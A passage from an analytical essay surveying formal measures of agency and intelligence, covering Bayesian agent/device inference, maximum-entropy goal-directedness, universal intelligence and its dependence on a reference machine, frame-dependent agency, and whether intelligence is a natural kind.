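The observer starts with many device hypotheses and many agent hypotheses. Each one gives a probability for the outputs that the observer recorded, given the inputs. Averaging these probabilities over all the device hypotheses, with a weight for each, gives a single number *M*(device), and doing the same for the agent hypotheses gives *M*(agent). If the observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule yields

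P(agent | record) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

These probabilities are tiny for any long record, so Orseau and his co-authors reported the negative natural logarithm of each one. A lower score means a better prediction, and a one-point difference between two scores means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. The observer learns about each situation separately. If the triangle has been in a situation three times and turned left each time, the observer gives a probability of 4/7 that it will turn left there again. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle wants one particular balloon and usually takes a shortest route to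 it, with an unknown rate of error. If its first three moves all follow a shortest route, the observer gives a probability of 4/5 that the next one will too, wherever the triangle is. So the observer learns faster under the agent hypotheses, but only if the triangle is heading for a balloon.

The table gives the scores for four of the paths, and the last column converts the differences into odds.

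| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

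The observer is more confident that the triangle is an agent when it wanders to the balloon than when it goes straight there, because the longer path contains more evidence. The calculation therefore measures the strength of the evidence for agency, so a probability of 0.92 does not mean that the system is 92 per cent of an agent. This leaves open whether agency comes in degrees.

Another limit is that the observer can only choose between "device" and "agent". On the random path, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device because "agent" did slightly worse. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both kinds of hypothesis.

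The most instructive path is one on which the triangle seems to change goals. It heads for the magenta balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device hypotheses score 64.5. The agent hypotheses score 30.3 if they allow the triangle to change goals and 92.1 if they require a single goal throughout. Two observers can therefore see the same path, calculate correctly and still disagree about what the triangle is. One who allows for changes of goal concludes that it is an agent, at odds of about 700 trillion to one, while one who doesn't concludes that it is a device, at odds of about a trillion to one.

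The observers' disagreement does not show that the answer is up to the observer, because the second observer was wrong to rule out changes of goal. The hypotheses that allow such changes predicted the path better by 62 points, a very large margin. An observer who was unsure whether to allow them could give half of the agent weight to each assumption. The agent score would then be 31.0, which still strongly supports the verdict "agent". When the goal does not change, allowing for changes lowers the score by at most about 4.6 points over 100 steps.

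If adding hypotheses helps, one could include every hypothesis that a computer could run, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Orseau and colleagues discussed this, but for an observer with unlimited computing power it almost removes the difference between agents and devices, much as happened with Nozick's Martians. One of the device programs will contain a general planner, which takes any goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding the planner to the description of its goal. The planner has a fixed length, so the device description is longer by at most that amount, however long the record becomes.

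To bring the difference back, Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising slow programs. But this penalty leaves out the time that agent hypotheses spend on planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they proposed giving less weight to goals, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. Nothing in the triangle's path determines how large this penalty should be. They also mentioned weights that reflect an observer's computing limits and background knowledge. In this case the verdict does depend on the observer, because how hard a calculation is depends on who has to do it.

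### How goal-directed is a mouse?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It can see where the cheese is and makes one move, left or right. We compare it with a family of imaginary mice that all want the cheese but differ in how reliably they go for it. A parameter β sets their reliability. At β = 0 the imaginary mouse moves at random, and as β increases it goes toward the cheese more and more often. Each imaginary mouse behaves as randomly as it can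 for its level of success, so that we assume nothing about it except its goal and its competence. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name. The measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(move | cheese position) − ln(1/*n*)]

where π_β is the probability that the imaginary mouse would make the move, *n* is the number of available moves, and E is the average over what the real mouse does.

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so the imaginary mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The imaginary mouse predicts the real one best when this probability is also 0.8, which happens when β = ln 2. Its predictions then have an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the real mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A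 mouse that always goes to the cheese can be predicted perfectly, which gives an average log probability of 0 and a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always avoiding the cheese is no more accidental than always finding it. They note that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. A system can get the top score by failing every time, so the measure is about agency, not intelligence.

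A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, so its goal-directedness toward cheese is 0, the lowest possible score. Its goal-directedness toward being at the left end is 0.69, the highest possible score. The score for the same behaviour therefore depends on which variable we choose.

MacDermott and colleagues list their measure's dependence on the chosen variables among its limitations. If we consider enough possible goals, any system that acts predictably scores as maximally directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. The score can also be too low, for example when a mouse is after something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about a system's goals, so a low score need not mean that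 the system has none.

The other limitations are practical. Researchers must be able to run alternative policies in the same environment, so to measure the payroll agent they would need a working copy of the payroll system. The calculation may be infeasible in large environments. The score covers only the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. A mouse with ten left-or-right choices can score up to 6.9, so we can't compare scores from short and long tasks without adjusting them.

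In one small experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without being blown over a cliff, and its goal-directedness score fell toward zero as the researchers made its moves more random. In another, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each target. The policy's goal-directedness toward the target fell as the target grew, because more policies could reach it by luck. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always made for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its moves very well.

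### Objections from stranger mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these measures fail in principle. In one of their examples there is no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other, and a mouse wandering at random can't be told apart from one looking for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They conclude that under the unqualified definition, an agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

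The formula gives a more sensible result than that. If every move is equally good for a goal, each imaginary mouse moves at random, whatever its β, so assuming the goal does not improve our predictions and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote that the no-cheese case scores 0, but object that 0 is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true but seems harmless, because we would not expect to learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it where there is no cheese. Still, the examples confirm that a score of 0 can mean either that a system lacks the goal or that it had no chance to show it.

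Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? We can settle some of these questions by experiment, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread. But any finite set of tests will leave several goals that would have produced the same behaviour, and the formula gives no way to decide which goals to put on the list. The payroll agent may have been trying to fix the fault, to make the tests pass or to please the person who asked. A firm can learn a good deal from tests that distinguish these goals, but it can only design such tests for goals it has already thought of.

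Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. What each mouse does depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or might have a poor sense of smell. The usual causal diagrams don't allow such loops, and the methods that do quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure AI agents that work with people or with each other. It makes the answer hard to calculate, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the observer.

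Looking for goals inside the system might avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that there is no common sign of it. They also say their classifiers may have been unsuited to the job, which seems likely to be at least part of the explanation. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two groups behave differently, the weights must contain that information in some form, and someone could recover it by running the networks. The experiment is better evidence that goals are hard to read from raw weights than that there are no internal facts about them.

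### Universal intelligence

For intelligence itself, the best-known formula comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whatever goes on inside the agent. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The rewards determine the goal. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it is never more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

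Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests reward people for following this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many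 environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure gives every agent a number, with no cut-off between intelligent and unintelligent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low despite excelling at chess, because it can do nothing else and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. They were unsure how a person would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses and many of the environments would look nothing like our world.

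The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If a language has built-in commands for drawing maps, programs that describe mazes will be short, while those that describe number puzzles may be longer. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

This can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose a navigator and a forecaster do equally well in every environment except a maze and a number puzzle. The navigator scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 on the puzzle, while the forecaster scores 0.3 and 0.8. On machine A, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the puzzle takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. On machine B it is the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters here.)

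| | Maze | Puzzle | Total on machine A | Total on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Forecaster | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.105 |

Although neither agent changes, the navigator is more than twice as intelligent as the forecaster on machine A and less than half as intelligent on machine B.

### What the invariance theorem repairs

The usual response is to cite the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. If the translators in both directions have at most *c* bits, switching machines changes an environment's weight and an agent's total score by at most a factor of 2^*c* each.

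The theorem limits how far scores can move, but it gives rankings almost no protection, because it guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 2^(2*c*) times as much as the other. In the example *c* is 3, so the navigator would need a lead of more than 64 to 1, and its lead was only 2.3 to 1. With translators of 100 bits, which would still be short, the lead would have to exceed 10⁶⁰ to 1.

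The choice of universal machine matters much less for prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor starting with a different machine makes at most a fixed number of additional errors on a computable sequence, because every new symbol gives it a chance to correct itself. An agent may not get that chance, since one bad action can cut it off from the evidence that would show it was wrong.

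Leike and Hutter used an extreme environment to show how much the choice of machine can distort scores. The agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives nothing. They chose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments.

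They applied the same trick to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine. For any AIXI, they could construct another machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. They could also choose a machine on which doing nothing is nearly the best policy. An AIXI built with a bad machine can also behave stupidly. If it starts out almost certain that abandoning some routine leads to hell, it will stick to the routine as long as this brings a modest reward, and will never discover that its belief is wrong.

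These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. We might require that a machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short translators. Yet the machine that deters AIXI from leaving a routine needs only about 10 additional bits to imitate the standard one when the bias is a thousand to one, and the translator in the other direction can be short too if the routine is simple. We would also still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by letting machines imitate each other at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over them, but he proved that no such distribution exists.

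A partial fix, noted in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is to choose the weights symmetrically so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to do this is to pair each environment with a twin in which high and low rewards are swapped, and give both the same weight. Any agent that ignores its rewards, including one that does nothing, then also scores 1/2. The heaven-and-hell trick also stops working, because the agent has to choose its first action before it has seen any reward. But symmetry between twins doesn't determine how much mazes should count compared with number puzzles, so the choice of weights can still change which of the navigator and the forecaster scores higher.

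Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine was simple, and they still described their measure as objective. Their expectation may be right, since an agent that does well almost everywhere will do well under almost any reasonable weights. This argument gives less reassurance about the systems people argue about, which are good at some things and bad at others. We also can't check by calculating the scores, because no program can compute *K* exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes the definition difficult to turn into a practical test.

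### Four conditions of agency

All these measures have the same kind of dependence. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable for agency, because any measurement of a system's agency needs a "reference frame", a set of choices we must make first. They start with a standard account on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argue that each condition requires a choice.

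First, there must be a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, we could draw the payroll agent's boundary around the language model alone, in which case the agent only produced text, or around the model and its tools, in which case it repaired a file.

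Second, the system must be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Drawing this distinction formally requires a model of causes and effects. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a system counts as an agent under one choice of causal variables but not under another.

Third, the system must have a goal, but goals are too easy to find, as with Dennett's lectern. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

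Finally, the system must adapt its actions to what happens to it. A program that follows a fixed table, with one action for each input, adapts in the sense that its actions depend on its inputs, but it never changes how it responds to a given input.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the other. The Legg–Hutter measure needs a reference machine for separate reasons.

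Some of the four choices are more troubling than others. Choosing a boundary mostly settles which thing we are asking about. "Is it raining?" has no answer until we name a place, but nobody thinks this makes rain subjective. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and rest their case on the other conditions too. But the choice about adapting looks similar to the choice of boundary, since "adapts its actions" and "changes its table" are different properties, and a program can have one without the other. The conditions about causes and goals support the argument better, because two people can ask what seems to be the same question about the same system and get opposite answers.

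On this account, a system has agency only if it meets all four conditions. Agency is therefore all or nothing once we have chosen a frame, just as a person either is or is not a legal adult under a given country's law. A mouse's goal-directedness is more like a plant's being a weed, which depends on what the gardener wants.

### Frames, velocity and objectivity

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only measures how well a system fits the model used to study it. Different interpretations can succeed in different contexts, and they argue that on Dennett's view there is no further fact about which goal the system really has.

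A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, as velocity does. If a woman walks at 1 metre per second toward the front of a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Her velocity is defined only relative to a frame, but everyone who uses the same frame and measures correctly gets the same answer. Inferring that something is not objective because it is relative therefore requires another premise.

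The formal measures pass this part of the test. Two people who agree on the hypotheses and their weights will calculate the same odds that the triangle is an agent. If they disagree about the hypotheses, each can still reproduce the other's result. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how a system fits a model, but that fit depends partly on the system. When we compare two real mice with the same imaginary mice, and one scores 0.19 while the other scores 0.69, the difference must come from the real mice.

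The comparison with velocity is also weaker because agency has no general rule for converting scores. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a velocity from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 30. Some facts also hold in both frames, such as how fast two passengers are approaching each other. But if we know that a mouse scores 0 for cheese, we can't work out its score for being on the left.

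But there are a few partial rules. The invariance theorem limits, very loosely, how much universal intelligence can change between machines. Rescaling a goal, so that cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, doesn't affect a mouse's goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate one, it must be at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the distant one. If the payroll agent can influence next month's payslips only through the payroll file, its score for the file can't be lower than its score for the payslips. With rules like these, someone using one frame can learn from someone using another, and more of them would make the comparison with velocity much closer.

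Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that several frames are possible. The triangle that appeared to change its mind shows that some frames are better than others, since one set of agent hypotheses predicted its path far better than the other. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Such a rule would eliminate many frames but would not always leave just one, because observers can differ, as Jones and Brown did, in how much accuracy they will give up to calculate less.

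A frame can also be best for a particular purpose without being best in general. The firm is responsible for what happens to its payroll file, so it has good reason to draw the boundary around the model and its tools together. An engineer comparing two language models would draw it around each model alone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept something like this. They don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions and to use the measures only where appropriate. They prefer to watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, looking for such things as persistence and sensitivity to norms. That would help with the problem of the two mice, but researchers would still need a frame to decide what counts as persistence.

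The most promising way to find a privileged frame is to intervene. Suppose a mouse has always found its cheese at the left end of a corridor. "It wants cheese" and "it wants to be on the left" predict its past behaviour equally well, and both give it the maximum score. If we move the cheese to the right and the mouse follows, only the first description still predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, though they leave this to future work. The observer chooses the intervention but does not determine where the mouse goes. If the same few variables kept passing such tests in mice, people and machines, that would be a reason to think they belong to the systems' causal structure and not just to our way of describing them.

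## What it would take for intelligence to be a natural kind

Experiments like moving the mouse's cheese could provide evidence that intelligence is a natural kind, but how much evidence we would need depends on what a natural kind is. Philosophers disagree about this, and their accounts set very different standards.

### Essences, mechanisms and stable clusters

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that the members of a natural kind share a hidden essence. Prospectors have often mistaken pyrite for gold because it is yellow and shiny, but pyrite is a compound of iron and sulphur. So "gold" can't simply mean "whatever has enough of gold's familiar properties". Kripke argued similarly that we can refer to Aristotle even if most of our beliefs about his life are false, so "Aristotle" can't simply mean "whoever fits enough of our descriptions of him".

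The philosopher Matthew Slater (2014) points out in *Natural Kindness* that an essence also explains why the familiar properties occur together, because it causes all of them. On this account, intelligence is a natural kind only if all intelligent things, and nothing else, share some underlying feature that makes them good at learning, solving problems and so on.

Many philosophers of biology prefer Richard Boyd's account for species such as sunflowers, which have no obvious essence. Boyd held that a cluster of properties is a natural kind if some causal mechanism keeps the properties together. He called this a "homeostatic property cluster", by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. No single property is necessary, so a tiger with three legs, no claws and no stripes is still a tiger. The mechanism explains why we can reliably infer the properties of new tigers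 from those we have observed. Philosophers call properties that support such inferences "projectible".

Slater argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind. Every up quark, one of the particles inside a proton, has a spin of ½ and a charge of ⅔, perhaps just because of a law of nature and not because any mechanism holds these properties together. Slater therefore requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, so that finding some of them in a thing is a reliable sign of the others. On his account, intelligence could be a natural kind even if nobody ever found a mechanism shared by people and intelligent machines.

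We can turn the three accounts into a checklist for any supposed kind.

| | Hidden essence | Cluster with a mechanism | Stable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the properties occur together? | Yes, unless something interferes | Usually | Usually |
| Does something keep them together? | A nature that all members share | A causal mechanism, which may have many parts | Not necessarily |
| Do findings transfer to new members? | Yes, if they follow from the essence | Usually, if the mechanism is the same | Usually, wherever the cluster is stable |
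| Where does membership end? | Where the essence is missing | Often at no exact point | Often at no exact point |

### General intelligence as a candidate

The best-known candidate from psychology is the general factor, or *g*, the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in people's scores on many different tests. Some psychologists and geneticists also treat *g* as a general mental ability that causes people to do well or badly on these tests. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, the philosopher Davide Serpico (2018) asks whether this ability could be a natural kind.

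He finds no essence behind test scores. Most people with low scores have no single cause in common. One had complications at birth, another was short of food as a child, and a third had little schooling. High scores are similar, since two people can get the same total by doing well on different parts of the test. A few conditions that lower scores do have a single underlying cause. People with phenylketonuria, for example, can't properly break down an amino acid found in many foods, and without a special diet it builds up and harms the developing brain.

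Defenders of a genetic essence often cite the high heritability of test scores, which most estimates put between 50 and 80 per cent. Heritability is the proportion of a population's variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, so we can infer little from it about what makes any one person intelligent. Serpico gives the example of having two arms, which is largely due to genes in almost everyone. If the only people with one arm had lost the other in a war, genetic differences would account for none of the variation, and the heritability of having two arms would be zero.

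Serpico also doubts that a quantity can be a natural kind. People vary continuously in height, and nobody thinks that height is a kind of person. If intelligence is like height, things have more or less of it, and it makes little sense to ask which things belong to the kind. However, a property can be real without being a kind. Temperature, for example, isn't a kind of thing, but it doesn't depend on an observer. One can therefore argue that intelligence is independent of observers without showing that it is a natural kind.

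Serpico next tries Boyd's account, taking the cluster to be people's performances on the various parts of a test and the mental processes behind them, and *g* to be the mechanism that keeps these together. This account allows two people with the same score to have quite different abilities. But it works only if *g* is a cause, and correlations between test scores can't establish that, because the scores might be correlated just because different tests make overlapping demands. Without a mechanism, Serpico argues, we have only a collection of properties. He compares intelligence to the speed at which animals escape from predators. We can measure that speed and rank animals by it, but it would make more sense to look for genes that affect muscles or legs than for genes for escape speed. He concludes that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind in any sense and would do better to study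 particular processes.

The argument against an essence is convincing, but the argument against a cluster depends on *g* being the only possible mechanism. Serpico himself notes that Boyd allowed a mechanism to consist of several causes, inside or outside the individual. The properties may even sustain each other. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith, an early supporter of Boyd, who described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that "maintain and reinforce each other". A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words helps her remember what she reads. Abilities that support each other could form a cluster even if no general ability underlies them, and Slater would not require even this mutual support.

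Serpico's evidence is also about differences between people, all of whom would be members of the kind. Such differences may not show what makes them members, just as differences in size between gold nuggets don't show what makes them gold. Comparing people with crows, chess programs and thermostats may be a more useful way to find out whether intelligence is a natural kind.

### Crows and apes

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that cognition is a natural kind, which he treats as a cluster of properties that make behaviour flexible. Selen Fettahoğlu's *Cognition As a Natural Kind* (2024) defends and extends his view. Buckner lists eight properties: sensitivity to context, fast learning, sorting things into classes, learning abstract relations, combining information from several senses, holding back impulses, putting separate pieces of knowledge together, and forming expectations and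 checking them. An animal needs several of these, but not all, to count as cognitive.

Crows and apes share many of the abilities associated with intelligence. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and New Caledonian crows make tools. Crows and ravens will wait for better food, and chimpanzees will wait several minutes for more food. Members of both groups can also work out relations they have not observed. Pinyon jays, which belong to the crow family, use what they know about the ranks of other birds to predict which of two will dominate. Yet the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago and probably lacked this cluster of abilities. Mammals rely on the prefrontal cortex for many of them. Birds have no prefrontal cortex and use a region with a different structure, which seems to have evolved separately.

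Fettahoğlu argues that crows and apes share a kind of cognition, even though biologists usually group species by common ancestry. Following Dennett's account of real patterns, she holds that cognition is real because it lets us describe compactly what an animal does and predict what it will do next. She argues that such a pattern can recur in separate branches of the evolutionary tree. Although Fettahoğlu defends natural kinds, she relies on Dennett, whose test of whether a pattern is real seems to be available to both sides of the debate.

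This reasoning could be circular, because we call an animal cognitive on the basis of its flexible behaviour and then predict that it will behave flexibly. Fettahoğlu replies that we can predict what the animal will do in situations where nobody has tested it. For example, we might expect a cognitive animal to find some way of stopping others from stealing its food. That is the right sort of evidence, but she does not measure how often such predictions succeed or how much the description compresses, and she offers her conclusion as a proposal. To go beyond a proposal, researchers would need to show that finding, say, four of the properties in a new species makes the other four much more likely.

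Cognition does fairly well on the checklist. Several of its properties occur together in distantly related animals, and there is some reason to expect findings about one species to transfer to others. It is less clear why these properties occur together. Neither shared ancestry nor a shared brain structure can be the whole explanation. Perhaps animals that have to find scattered food and compete with clever neighbours benefit from having all of these abilities at once. If that kind of pressure is the mechanism, a machine might acquire the same cluster by training on similarly varied problems.

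Buckner's view is about cognition, so we need a further premise to apply it to intelligence. We could suppose a system is intelligent if it has enough of these properties to a high enough degree. The payroll agent has some of them. It formed an expectation about each repair, ran the code and noticed that the first two had failed. But its trouble with renamed columns suggests it had not learned the abstract structure of the problem, which an experienced bookkeeper would have seen at once.

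### Where membership ends

Fettahoğlu thinks Buckner's theory gives cognition a threshold, because an animal with only scattered signs of flexibility does not yet have a cluster. But she doesn't specify how many properties make a cluster. Eight properties can be present or absent in 256 combinations. If an animal needs at least five of them, 93 combinations qualify. Lowering the requirement to four adds another 70, more than a quarter of the 256. The properties themselves also come in degrees, since one animal may wait ten seconds for a better reward and another ten minutes.

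Boyd's account allows for such borderline cases, so showing that intelligence is a natural kind would not settle whether the payroll agent is intelligent.

Henry Taylor (2018) also argues, in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, that on Boyd's account there may be no definite answer to whether a category is a kind at all. Boyd requires members to share a "large" number of properties, which is vague, and he does not specify how much detail to use in describing the properties or the mechanism. Taylor's main example is a dispute between Daniel Weiskopf and Edouard Machery over whether concepts form a natural kind. Weiskopf takes the fact that all concepts can combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon", as evidence that they belong together. Machery agrees that they combine but thinks that different sorts of concept do so through different processes. They are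 describing the same minds in different amounts of detail, so Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind.

Whether crows and apes share a mechanism for intelligence also depends on how finely we describe it. Both have a brain region that controls flexible behaviour, which counts as a shared mechanism in a rough description but not in a finer one, because the regions have different structures. If we compare people with language models, even the rough description will be hard to agree on. Anyone who wants a sharp boundary for intelligence therefore needs a separate argument for it, such as evidence that the mechanism itself is either present or absent.

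### Block's lookup table

Nearly all the evidence for these clusters comes from behaviour. Many people suspect that a system could behave intelligently in every respect and still not be intelligent, because its internal process was of the wrong kind. The most famous argument for this is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that could converse perfectly well without thinking. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

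Block began by improving the view he wanted to attack. Turing's test relies on human judges, who can be too harsh or too lenient. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block didn't want the nature of intelligence to depend on how gullible people are, so he replaced the judge with the stricter requirement that an intelligent system be able to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He required only the capacity to do this, so someone who is paralysed, or who would rather seem stupid, can still count as intelligent.

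Suppose a team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine meets Block's requirement for conversations of that length, but it only looks up the next line. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

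Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the judge types only 100 words in the hour and has just ten sensible choices for each, the machine needs replies to 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument still works, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition. But the payroll agent, like any actual machine, can't be storing a reply to everything that anyone might type. The lookup table therefore gives us no reason to think that a system small enough to exist could do as well without any thought.

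Block's conclusion is also weaker than an essentialist would need. He imagined that we meet Martians, talk and trade with them, and enjoy their films, and then discover that they process information very differently from us. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. So he rules out lookup tables without claiming that only one sort of process qualifies. If he is correct, intelligence depends on what happens inside a system, but the processes that qualify might have nothing else in common.

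### What success at many goals guarantees

A theorem from Google DeepMind shows that some kinds of behaviour reveal something about what a system has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could succeed at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. They defined a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the environment's current state and the agent's action.

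Their proof applies to simple environments. There are finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the rules never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot has to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The length of the longest sequence the agent can handle is *n*. The agent need not be perfect, but it must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows what such an agent would do can work out each true probability *P* with an error of at most

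√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

We offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and give it two ways to succeed: either the door opens 60 times or fewer, or it opens more than 60 times. The agent's first move has to show which result it is aiming for. If it chooses "more than 60", the door probably opens more than about 60 per cent of the time. We then try 70, 80 and so on, and the number at which the agent changes its choice is our estimate. An imperfect agent may change at slightly the wrong number, so the estimate has some error.

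If the true probability is one half, a perfect agent that can handle sequences of 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1. With 5,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.01. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has to handle 501 subgoals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have learned a good deal if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the estimate from a perfect agent with 51 subgoals could still be off by about six times the true probability.

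None of this holds for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this type may reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

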